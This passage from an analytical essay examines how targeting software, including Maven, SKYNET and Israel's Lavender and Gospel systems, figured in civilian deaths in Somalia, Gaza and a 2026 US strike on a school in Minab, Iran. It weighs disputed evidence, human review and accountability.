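| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths rose mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from a rise in deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5, but a rise that small could easily occur by chance in samples of this size.

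Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and the version for The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), repeats this conclusion. Palantir, which replaced Google as Maven's technology partner, replied that the software is critical to protecting civilians. The figures don't support Palantir's claim, but they also don't show that Maven caused the additional deaths, and Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed.

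The most important of these is a policy change in March 2017, when President Donald Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. The looser rules covered all of the second period, but only about the last nine months of the first.

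Longer trends also suggest that policy drives the number of strikes. The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 48 strikes in Obama's eight years, 219 in Trump's first term and 51 in Joe Biden's four years. If Maven had been driving the number, strikes should not have fallen so far under Biden, when the software was still in use. According to Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*, an investigation covering Somalia and three other countries linked civilian casualties to the rules for authorising strikes.

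The casualty data have weaknesses too. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism gathered much of the information from before 2019, according to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, so the people keeping the record changed partway through the second period. On the same page, Airwars estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007. The study's minimum for just four years is 104, which exceeds Airwars' minimum for the whole period, probably because the study includes alleged strikes that Airwars does not consider likely to be American.

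Official figures are not a reliable count of civilian casualties. The Intercept (2020) reported that AFRICOM's internal documents listed allegations of at least 18 civilians killed or wounded in attacks in the first half of 2019, but that AFRICOM acknowledged no civilian casualties for that year. Amnesty International found credible evidence of 14 civilian deaths in only five strikes, according to The Nation's *Death From Above*. To separate the software's effect from the policy's, researchers would need the Pentagon to disclose which strikes Maven had aided, so they could compare them with other strikes under the same rules.

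The early software was unreliable. Bot Mutiny cites a book in which the journalist Katrina Manson reports that the first models had a detection accuracy below 30 per cent in new terrain, and sometimes below 10. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers trained these models on Somali footage.

A correct detection can also lead to civilian deaths. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. By Shabibi's account, the vehicle was carrying three men home from work at an olive press. Two died and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. People decided that the men were a threat after Maven drew attention to them, and nothing published suggests that the software had labelled them as fighters.

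### Did the meaning of "militant" change?

The CIA at first looked for named leaders, but after 2008 it could attack on the basis of a pattern of behaviour. This is good evidence that practice changed, but officials may have kept the ordinary concept of a militant and merely accepted weaker evidence, as a prosecutor can bring theft charges on thinner evidence without redefining theft. Nobody has published a comparison of officials' judgements before and after the change, which would show whether their concept changed too.

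The reported counting rule comes closer to redefining "militant", since it made sex, age and location enough for the label. If a man's presence beside an al-Qaeda leader is only evidence that he was a militant, and not the criterion for being one, then learning that he had come to repair a generator would clear him. The rule allowed for such corrections, so in principle it kept the word's ordinary meaning. In practice, somebody had to investigate the death in a place that few investigators could reach. Until they did, "militant" on the official record could mean little more than a man who had been near a target.

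Policy is the more likely cause of any change. Bush approved signature strikes four years before the SKYNET slides and nine years before Maven reached Somalia. SKYNET's idea of a courier also came from people, because analysts chose the seven phones, searched for the keyword and decided which journeys looked interesting. They then checked the results partly against a list of phones the agency was already monitoring.

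Older technology may have had more influence than either program. Drones that could watch a village for weeks and phone records covering a whole country gave analysts a great deal of information about movements and contacts, and many of the signatures consisted of these. If analysts used SKYNET's scores for years, their idea of a militant could have narrowed further. The notes they wrote about suspects before and after SKYNET arrived might show whether this happened, but the NSA has not released those notes.

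## Lavender: scoring people as suspected fighters in Gaza

Lavender is an Israeli system that scored people in Gaza as suspected fighters. Much more is public about it than about SKYNET. Nobody outside the US government knows whether anyone was ever killed because of a SKYNET score. For +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that in the first weeks of the war the army bombed people in their homes with little evidence beyond a high score. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject that account.

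The war began after Hamas and its allies attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, killing about 1,200 people and taking about 250 hostages. Gaza's Health Ministry, which does not separate civilians from fighters in its count, had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026, according to *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026). The essay accuses Israel of genocide, and Israel denies breaking international law.

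Outsiders know about Lavender mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli analysts, as *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) points out. These sources are anonymous, and RUSI, a British defence institute, cautions in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that nobody can fully judge the claims without access to the IDF's systems. The best independent check is *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley et al., 2024), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials and a review of dozens of military records.

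### What the two systems did

According to the officers, Lavender gave almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned the features of known members and looked for those features in everyone else. +972 did not publish Lavender's list of features, but a 2021 book by an officer who later commanded Israel's signals intelligence unit describes a similar machine. The book's examples of features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) objects that being displaced by war is enough to make people change phones and move house that often.

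A second system, the Gospel, proposes buildings as targets. The IDF says that the system combines intelligence and points analysts to objects that may have links to armed groups, and that analysts must then investigate independently and get an officer's approval. Aviv Kochavi, a former military chief, said that during the fighting of May 2021 the Gospel produced 100 proposed targets in one day, whereas the army had previously found 50 a year. The number of attacks also rose. The army said it had hit 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war. According to Ben Daniel, that is more than twice the total for the 51-day war of 2014.

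By contrast, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied using any AI that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist, in a statement that The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024). Kingsley gives the database description some support, since 16 soldiers and officials described Lavender as one of several databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses. The denial is hard to believe, because in a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University the head of the signals unit's AI centre described a system that compared people with lists of known militants, ranked them by similarity and applied a threshold. He also stressed that people made the final decisions, and he gave the lecture before the war, so it cannot show how the army used such scores during it.

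### Three disputed numbers

#### 37,000 people

Four of +972's sources said Lavender marked some 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, most of them junior. The figure is the size of the list at its peak, not a count of people the army attacked or killed. The IDF denied that any kill list existed and said the database was not a list of people eligible for attack.

Other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", tracked people on the list and alerted an officer when one of them entered the family home. One officer recalled one day adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the pace of attacks had dropped.

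The sources don't agree on how long this lasted. One said the mass bombing of junior suspects happened only in the first week or two, after which the army wanted to save bombs. Others said that permission to adopt Lavender's output wholesale came about two weeks into the war, and that everyone it had marked went onto the tracking lists some weeks later. Different units may have done different things. But the accounts conflict, so nobody can work out from the published testimony how many people died because of a Lavender score.

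#### One in ten

The permission reportedly came after intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found that 90 per cent were right about the person's affiliation with Hamas. If the 10 per cent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been marked wrongly. Because this rate is the share of marked people who were marked wrongly, it already includes the effect of the low base rate, which outweighed SKYNET's tiny error rates.

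No outside body has audited the figure, and the IDF says Lavender does not identify anyone. Formosa Deportiva's *NAZA review* mentions a permitted error rate of 15 per cent. That rate comes from testimony in *NAZA*, a 2026 documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor in which 24 anonymous Israeli military insiders describe the bombing.

In a sample of 300, chance would shift a result of 90 per cent by only three or four points either way. The larger uncertainty in the test is what the checkers counted as correct. "Affiliated with Hamas" is a wider category than "fighter", because Hamas also ran Gaza's government. A checker who accepted a ministry clerk as affiliated would have marked Lavender correct on someone the army could not lawfully attack.

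#### Twenty seconds

A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each person, reviewed dozens a day and had "zero added value as a human". At that speed, one person could review the list of 37,000 names in about 206 hours, whereas spending an hour on each name would take more than 18 working years.

The IDF replied that analysts must independently verify that every target meets the legal definition. Kingsley cited at least eight officers who said that practice differed between units. Some officers confirmed a man as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The IDF denied that this was policy and said that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

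Israeli reserve officers interviewed for an academic study published in 2026 also described colleagues who distrusted scores. They said that analysts wanted a story they could defend to a more senior officer and a lawyer, and that the army had abandoned many systems because users did not believe the numbers.

The 20-second account is therefore probably wrong as a description of the whole army. It is more believable as a description of some units in the early weeks, since Kingsley's three officers support its central point. B. also said that permission to bomb still depended on an estimate of civilian deaths, so the 20 seconds were not the entire procedure.

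### Who counted as an "operative"

The IDF is right that an army may lawfully attack members of an armed group, even when they are asleep. But only people with a combat role count as members, so being on Hamas's payroll does not by itself make a police officer or rescue worker a fighter.

People blurred this line before the software made any prediction. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included data from employees of the Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers, in its examples of operatives. If those examples included a rescue worker who called the same dispatcher 20 times a night and drove towards every explosion, the program would give higher scores to other people who called and moved in the same way. This would count as a success in a test against the team's labels.

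The threshold mattered as well. B. said that commanders were constantly shouting for more targets, and that on days without enough of them his unit attacked people with lower scores. Some invented numbers show the effect. Let 10,000 people score above 80, of whom 9,000 are fighters, so that a test finds 90 per cent accuracy. Lowering the threshold to 70 adds 5,000 people, of whom half are fighters. The accuracy of the longer list is

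(9,000 + 2,500) / 15,000 ≈ 77 per cent,

and officers who still quote the test result are now wrong by 13 points.

B. described the threshold as the bar for "what a Hamas operative is", and said that when the army defined the term more broadly, the machine brought up police and civil defence staff. He treated two different changes as one. A lower threshold accepts weaker evidence that a man is a fighter, while a broader definition includes men who are not fighters. An officer looking at the screen could not have told which had happened, because either change produces more names. Downey (2025), in *The alibi of AI*, argues that where people did intervene in such thresholds, they seem to have widened the category of target instead of questioning it. B.'s account fits this argument, but he is only one source.

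In the units +972 describes, reviewers checked that the voice they heard was male. Neither group has women in its military wing, so a woman's voice meant that the machine had made a mistake. The check was quick and caught some errors, but it could not detect a civilian man wrongly marked as a fighter. B. said that most mistakes arose when a fighter had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, all of whom would pass the check. As with "military-age male" in the American drone strikes, reviewers had to confirm little more than a trait that most fighters share.

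Within the same army, in the same weeks, a "confirmed" operative could be a man an analyst had heard discussing his role in the military wing, or a man whose name was on a list and whose voice sounded male.

### Did the officers' concept change?

Nobody has published a comparison of how the same officers sorted people without scores before and after they worked with Lavender, but the testimony allows some guesses.

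Many of the mistakes seem to have come from false records. A fighter's brother was carrying a phone registered to the fighter, or a database was out of date, as six officers told Kingsley. Much of the rest came from officers obeying orders. +972's sources said the army told them to treat Lavender's output as an order, without needing to ask why it had picked someone. This differs slightly from automation bias, because an officer may follow an order while privately doubting it.

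Several officers doubted Lavender's labels. B. said that police and civil defence staff "don't really endanger soldiers". The source from the training team said the loose labels had bothered him, and another officer called the junior men "garbage targets". A person can complain that a list of fighters includes people who are not fighters only if he still has a separate idea of what a fighter is, so these complaints are evidence against concept change in these officers. They are little guide to what their colleagues thought, because an officer who had absorbed the machine's category would have noticed nothing worth telling a reporter.

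The army's official definition of a "human target" used to mean a senior commander whom it could kill at home even with civilians around, but after 7 October it covered every member of Hamas's military wing. Lookouts and money changers suspected of handling Hamas's funds also counted as military targets. Leaders widened the category in an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October, about two weeks before the reported permission to rely on Lavender. This sequence suggests that policy changed the concept and the software then supplied the names.

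Such tools may still have affected what leaders were prepared to order, since an order to attack tens of thousands of men would have been of little use to an army that could find only a few dozen. B. also said that the statistical approach "sets you to a certain norm and standard", but he seems to have meant how much error officers came to regard as normal, not what they meant by "operative". The case notes of analysts who served both before and after October 2023 might show whether their criteria for calling someone an operative also changed.

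### Fifteen or twenty civilians

Two of +972's sources said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative, regardless of his importance, and that nobody weighed the individual case. One said the principle of proportionality "did not exist" in practice. The IDF replied that its procedures require an individual assessment for each target and that it does not make such assessments "categorically".

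Later reporting supports the number. Kingsley found that the order of 7 October authorized mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier wars, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt, and could sometimes risk five. A second order, on 8 October, allowed strikes to endanger a total of up to 500 civilians a day, and the army dropped this limit two days later. From 5 November, officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians when attacking low-ranking men who posed no imminent threat. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed and said that they remained lawful.

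According to *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026), the military says the expected toll determined how senior the approving officer had to be, and that this officer still had to judge whether the harm was excessive.

Other armies also use preset figures. The Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* notes that Western armies routinely estimate civilian harm in advance, and may change the weapon, issue a warning or cancel the strike as a result. An American general who helped run the air war against Islamic State said that his forces typically allowed no civilian deaths in a strike on a low-level commander. A strike that would kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of US Central Command.

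Critics say that such a limit replaces the proportionality judgement that the law requires for each attack. For example, a limit of 20 civilian deaths permits a strike on a junior man at home with 12 relatives and neighbours, whether he will fire rockets in the morning or only guards an empty storeroom. In the second case, the military advantage is close to nothing.

A limit on expected civilian deaths makes officers' decisions more consistent, which is a good reason to have one. Without a limit, an officer who lost a friend last week may accept 30 deaths where a calmer colleague would accept three, and a family's survival shouldn't depend on which of them is on duty. But consistency is worth much less if the limit is so high that nearly every house falls under it, and it doesn't protect the storeroom guard's neighbours if officers stop weighing whether a strike is justified once the estimate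 is below 20.

The dispute therefore depends on what officers did within the limit, which the wording of an order cannot settle. "Up to 20" can mean that an officer must ask a superior before going higher, or that 20 is acceptable. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, similarly worried that mid-ranking officers might read the daily limit of 500 as a quota. The witnesses in *NAZA* say that 20 became the benchmark. The Times of Israel's *NAZA's claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* replies that the film offers no independent verification and that only one interviewee supports its gravest claim, a strike in which planners expected 500 civilian deaths. The military denies ever approving anything close to that. The film-makers say they checked testimony against classified documents and that some of their witnesses took part in final approvals.

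A limit also protects people only if the estimate is any good. When officers had no time for close surveillance, they used a model that split Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone use in each with its pre-war level. They then assumed that a building had emptied at the same rate as its sector. If phone use suggested that 80 per cent of a neighbourhood had left, a house with 16 pre-war residents would be down to

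16 × 0.2 ≈ 3 people.

The Malaka family's house stood in a largely deserted area on the edge of Gaza City and had 16 residents before the war. Relatives had since moved in, and 52 people were inside when a strike aimed at a tunnel hit the house in November 2023. Two surviving brothers counted at least 42 dead. An officer could conscientiously weigh the model's estimate of three deaths against the value of a tunnel and still misjudge the strike, because the estimate was far too low. According to 11 officers, the army rarely counted the dead after strikes, so it could hardly find out how wrong the model was. The model's estimate is a clearer failure of machine-generated knowledge than anything reported about Lavender's scores.

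### Why an army with lawyers wanted AI

The scale of the bombing makes the use of targeting software puzzling, because an army that wants to flatten a district does not need to tell one house from another. Ben Daniel retells an Israeli newspaper's account of an exchange two days into the war, in which Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had hit only 1,500 targets and not 5,000. The chief of staff said the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, and Netanyahu answered, "I don't care about targets."

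The 2026 study of Israeli reserve officers argues that the army wanted AI because it had to justify its strikes. Israeli procedure requires a legal justification for each air strike, lawyers take part in the approval process, and pilots expect to attack something that counts as a target. People could write these justifications for a few dozen men on their own, and for thousands with software that gathers the scattered data about each person or building and ranks the cases most likely to win approval. Each strike then has its own file and justification, and together the justifications cover most of a neighbourhood. Ben Daniel similarly concludes that the law reveals little about the total because it applies to attacks one at a time.

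The officers in the study saw the procedure as a real restraint. One said that the Gospel would not accept a target without two independent sources, and that nobody could persuade it to, as they might a colleague. Another had tested AI against intelligence officers and found that relying on the officers would have killed more innocent people. Senior figures reportedly proposed sending the highest-scoring targets straight to the aircraft, but the army refused, partly because it wanted a person to be accountable for each decision. In a statement to the Washington Post, carried by the NZ Herald, the IDF likewise said that its tools "minimised collateral damage" and made the process more accurate.

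Both sides could be right, because a lower error rate can come with many more deaths. For example, if analysts produce 50 targets by hand and get ten wrong, then produce 1,000 with software and get 50 wrong, the error rate falls from 20 to 5 per cent but the number of mistaken attacks rises fivefold. If each attack also kills two bystanders, bystander deaths rise from 100 to 2,000.

The study's weak point is its claim that the army could not have bombed on this scale without the justifications. The study admits that nobody knows whether pilots would have refused to drop the bombs. Armies have destroyed cities without AI, and on the study's own account, anger after 7 October and government policy explain much of the bombing. Still, the argument identifies a problem that better classifiers would not fix. Even if Lavender had made no errors and listed no rescue workers, the army would still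 have bombed thousands of family homes under a rule that allowed 20 other deaths in each.

### Dignity and systematic killing

Some objections to choosing people by score don't depend on errors or totals. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argued in 2012 that killing someone is justified only if a human being has considered the reasons for killing that particular person. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, held that a machine treats the people it selects as mere targets rather than unique human beings, and that they have no one whose humanity they can appeal to. Campaigners call reducing people to data "digital dehumanisation".

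Critics answer that lawful weapons already treat their victims no better. An artillery crew firing at a trench knows nothing about the men in it, and a soldier killed by a shell, they argue, dies with no more dignity than one selected by an algorithm. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher has similarly argued that it makes no difference to the victim whether a human controlled the weapon.

This reply is strong if the argument concerns what victims suffer, but weaker if it concerns why they were chosen. The men in the trench are targets because they are soldiers holding a position, which they know, and they can surrender. A man with a high score may be a target because he changed his phone twice and his cousin is in a suspect chat group. He can't know this, so he can't explain it or stop doing it. The objection then applies to any method that gives its targets no way to stop being targets, including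 an informant's secret tip, and it is much weaker if an analyst goes on to establish that the man is a fighter. Asaro and Heyns were writing about weapons that decide alone, so their argument applies to Lavender only where the officer's check added as little as B. says his did.

Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, in a 2023 article on autonomous weapons, focused on the people who kill rather than the people killed. They fear systematic killing, in which procedure and routine divide up the work until nobody involved has to regard the target as a person or feel responsible for the killing. Ben Daniel applies this argument to Gaza. He thinks the scores reduced Palestinians to entries on a list and let officers see themselves as technicians. Some of the testimony fits this view. B. said, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." An officer told +972 Magazine that if one attack fell through,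 he immediately moved on to the next target, since another 36,000 were waiting.

B. meant this partly as praise. He trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and other officers described a mood of revenge at the time. Procedure can restrain angry people, which is why armies require legal review and checklists before a strike. Renic and Schwarz worry about procedures that remove hesitation along with anger. Whether Lavender's did so depended on choices an army can make, such as how many names an analyst had to clear in a day and whether anyone checked more about the person on the phone than his sex.

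## The Minab school strike and the Maven Smart System

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, US missiles struck a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab during morning lessons. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), and an American military database still listed it as part of that base. This label was an outdated fact, unlike Lavender's scores, which were predictions about people.

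The fullest account comes from officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who spoke anonymously to the Los Angeles Times for *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The Pentagon has not published the investigation, so outsiders cannot check the officials' statements against it.

### What Maven does

US forces took Maven to Somalia in 2017 as a tool for labelling drone video. It has since become the main software American staff use to plan strikes. The current version, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines more than 150 data inputs, including satellite imagery.

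Palantir's software organises data as objects. Each object represents one thing in the world and has a type, such as "ship" or "facility", properties, such as coordinates, and links to other objects. A planner can search for every facility linked to the IRGC's navy and get a list in seconds. The list is accurate only if the types and links are. If a school's object has the type "naval facility", a search for naval facilities will return the school, and everyone who opens the object will see the wrong type first.

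Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Maven can also suggest targets and help staff rank ways of hitting them, down to the fuel and munitions required. In past conflicts, staff spent hours listing proposed targets and assessing how each served the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes, according to people involved in the Pentagon's review.

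Reports differ on how Maven used Claude, the language model whose terms of use the Pentagon and Anthropic were disputing that month. Albergotti writes that Claude scanned and summarised documents, and that language models were still a long way from making targeting decisions. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Both accounts could be loosely true, because a model that summarises files for a system that ranks them has some influence on the ranking. No published account establishes whether Claude processed the file on the school.

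### The record and the school

The school shared a block with buildings of the IRGC's navy. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from March 2026, the school was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016. A fence was built, the watchtowers were removed, and the building was given three public entrances. The asphalt yard also gained markings for a sports pitch, and the walls got a coat of blue and pink paint. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows the bright walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school had had an online presence for years, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

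American planners took their information about the site from a database run by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering changes by hand. According to The Decoder, an automated replacement is years behind schedule, and in Syria in the mid-2010s some American target data was 10 or 20 years old.

In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes at Minab and logged remarks about them in a tool that had no connection to the main database, so the remarks never reached the people who chose targets. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody changed the entry.

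The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, when the painted walls and play markings were already there. If the report is right, staff may have mistaken a picture of a school for one of a base, much as the crew of the Vincennes mistook a climbing airliner for an attacker. They may also never have looked at the picture closely.

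### More than a thousand targets in a day

In late February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air attack. Planners wanted strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and the IRGC's navy was a high priority. According to The New Indian Express, the collapse of diplomatic negotiations left staff only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. Staff entered the Minab site, still classified as an IRGC facility, into Maven with the others, and it came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day.

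Cohen reports for CNN in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence about potential targets was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings were part of the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets.

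The site then went through the usual human reviews by intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and operational commanders. Confidence in its military classification stayed high throughout. Commanders can also ask for target vetting, which checks whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but nobody has established whether anyone asked for it.

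### The attack and the dead

The missiles hit between about 10:00 and 10:45 a.m. Just Security counted three, while the Los Angeles Times, writing six months later with the help of officials from the investigation, reported two. After the first impact, the principal reportedly moved pupils into an inner prayer room and phoned their parents to collect them, but the second missile hit that room.

Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* found that guided weapons had directly struck the school and 12 structures in the IRGC compound next to it. Human Rights Watch's *US/Israel* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from the munitions' entry points in the buildings, and found that a wall separated the school from the base. UN investigators later concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to NHPR's *U.N.-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran* (2026). The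 weapons were accurate in the narrow sense that Suchman criticises, since they landed where the planners had aimed them.

Counts of the dead differ. *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (ABC Color, 2026), a dispatch from the Spanish news agency EFE, lists 156 people: 120 pupils, 26 staff members, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) cites an independent count of 157, including 123 children. *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that the UN investigators counted more than 150 dead, about 120 of them children.

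Iranian officials and state media give higher figures. Some reports say state media counted 168 dead in total, and others say 168 children and 14 adults, so the total may have been misreported as the number of children. Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died. The later, more detailed counts agree closely, so the true toll is probably about 156. On EFE's list, 73 of the 120 dead pupils were boys, so the common description of the school as a girls' school is wrong.

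### The investigations

Cohen reported that within a week of the strike, the first two stages of a routine damage assessment indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, analysts normally study all the relevant intelligence to determine what happened. Nobody had ordered that stage by early July, which Cohen's sources called unprecedented for such a notable strike. A US official replied that an independent investigation had replaced it because the incident clearly needed a more thorough inquiry.

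A general from outside US Central Command (CENTCOM), which had carried out the attack, led that investigation. Members of Congress say the general submitted a first version of the findings in April. CENTCOM has kept it since, and the same US official said the delay was because the failures went back years and needed further study. CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, linked the explosion to an American strike in testimony to the House of Representatives in May. President Trump said in July that nobody would ever be able to say what had happened. The Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November, ABC Color reported.

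On 17 September, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported that it had found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. That is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would apply, and the mission cannot prosecute anyone. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a White House spokeswoman replied that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

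### Why the error survived

Officials, journalists and lawyers have offered several explanations, which compete for attention more than they contradict one another.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| People failed to update the record | The military label outlasted the building's conversion by about ten years, and the 2019 remarks went nowhere | It does not explain why later reviewers accepted such an old label |
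| Maven recommended the site | The school came out of Maven as a first-day target | Staff ranking targets by hand would have started from the same record |
| Staff expected Maven to catch errors | Officials from the investigation said that some CENTCOM personnel did | Commanders reportedly bypassed warnings that they did receive |
| The Pentagon cut its civilian-harm teams | CENTCOM's team went from ten people to one, and no member reviewed the site | The review was not mandatory and might not have found the school |

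Albergotti blames human failure, citing former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. In this account, analysts missed changes in satellite images and either overlooked public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. The 1999 US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which reportedly relied on an outdated map, lends this account some support. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a career that had withered from neglect during two decades of counterterrorism.

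Albergotti wrote in March, before officials from the investigation had described its findings. Their account still includes the human failure but adds that some personnel relied too much on Maven. Just Security had suggested that such software "may have laundered" an old mistake by giving it an air of analytical confidence. This is plausible, since an analyst could easily take Maven's recommendation as further support for the label, even though the recommendation depended on it. But nobody has published what Maven displayed about the site, so there is no way to tell how confident the recommendation looked.

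A Palantir spokesperson said that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data, but added that users of tools such as Maven often come to understand them differently from what the contract says. An analyst who sees a polished screen that merges 150 sources may reasonably assume that the software compares them. Palantir's denial addresses the charge that Maven malfunctioned. It would not excuse the company if it knew that users had this false belief and did nothing to correct it, though no published evidence shows that it knew.

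The Pentagon had built up its civilian-harm teams after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later dismantled most of them, cutting several teams by roughly 90 per cent to fewer than 20 people. Their work included mapping the civilian surroundings of a target and proposing less risky ways to strike it. Mapping the surroundings of a naval base means looking at the neighbouring buildings, which might well have been enough in this case. However, even the old team of ten would have had only a few days to cover more than 100 targets per person.

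#### Would more automation have found the school?

Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this error, because it can take in far more information than human analysts. Software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel already existed, but reviewers commonly used it only on targets where they had noticed an anomaly. A reviewer with an outdated picture noticed nothing odd, so the software would have been used to check the school only if somebody already had doubts about it.

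Checking every target automatically would avoid this problem. The Decoder mentions a proposal to compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. Some invented numbers show why this could work even in a hurry. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 listed sites are now civilian. A check that flags nine of the ten, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 990, produces

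9 + 50 ≈ 59 flags.

Reviewing them at half an hour each would take about 30 hours, which five analysts could finish in a day. Reviewing all 1,000 sites at the same rate would take 500 hours.

Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for facts that would disqualify the target. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function had already caught some anomalies. This is good evidence for Albergotti's view that automation can help. The addition also means that the version staff used in February lacked a check that some of them thought it had.

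A better check would still work only if commanders acted on it. They reportedly bypassed the warnings about old data, perhaps because such warnings appeared on many targets and didn't indicate which ones had changed. General warnings had the same weakness in Vicente and Matute's experiments. A message that a primary school advertises itself at the target's coordinates would be much harder to dismiss.

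### Humans at every stage

Admiral Cooper said humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. Nothing published contradicts this. By the usual labels, humans were in the loop throughout. The strike belongs near the top of Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale of human control, because software suggested targets and people chose or approved them. The rules under discussion in Geneva would not have applied, since a Tomahawk that flies to coordinates a person chose is not an autonomous weapon.

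The reviewers failed as a safeguard because they all started from the same false premise. Suppose that each of five reviewers overlooks one wrongly listed site in five. If they check in different ways, so that their mistakes are unrelated, all five will overlook the same site with a probability of

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032,

or about one in 3,000. If all five read the same database entry and look no further, they make the same mistake together, and the chance of missing the site is at least one in five. Adding a sixth reviewer who reads the same entry changes nothing. A lawyer who asks whether a naval facility is a lawful target will correctly answer yes.

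The strike most clearly failed Roff and Moyes's condition of accurate information about the context. They also require a person to start the attack while that information is still relevant, and here it was about ten years out of date. The commanders had the power to refuse the target, and as far as anyone knows the missile worked properly. The commanders had little time, but they, or the politicians above them, had largely chosen the timetable.

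Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition was not met either, because the presence of a school was an overwhelming reason to hold fire and the software and staff together did not respond to it. Probably no one met their tracing condition, which requires someone to both understand the system and accept responsibility for its effects. Palantir regarded errors in the data as the government's concern, while some of CENTCOM's staff thought the software would find them.

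It is less clear whether anyone could have intervened once the attack had begun. Just Security asks whether staff knew the result of the first impact before the next missile arrived, or had programmed the strikes in advance with no reassessment between them. The delegates in Geneva who wanted people to remain able to act on their judgement throughout an operation had in mind this sort of chance to reassess. At Minab it would have helped only if someone had been watching the building and had recognised it as a school.

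### A false record, and some deference

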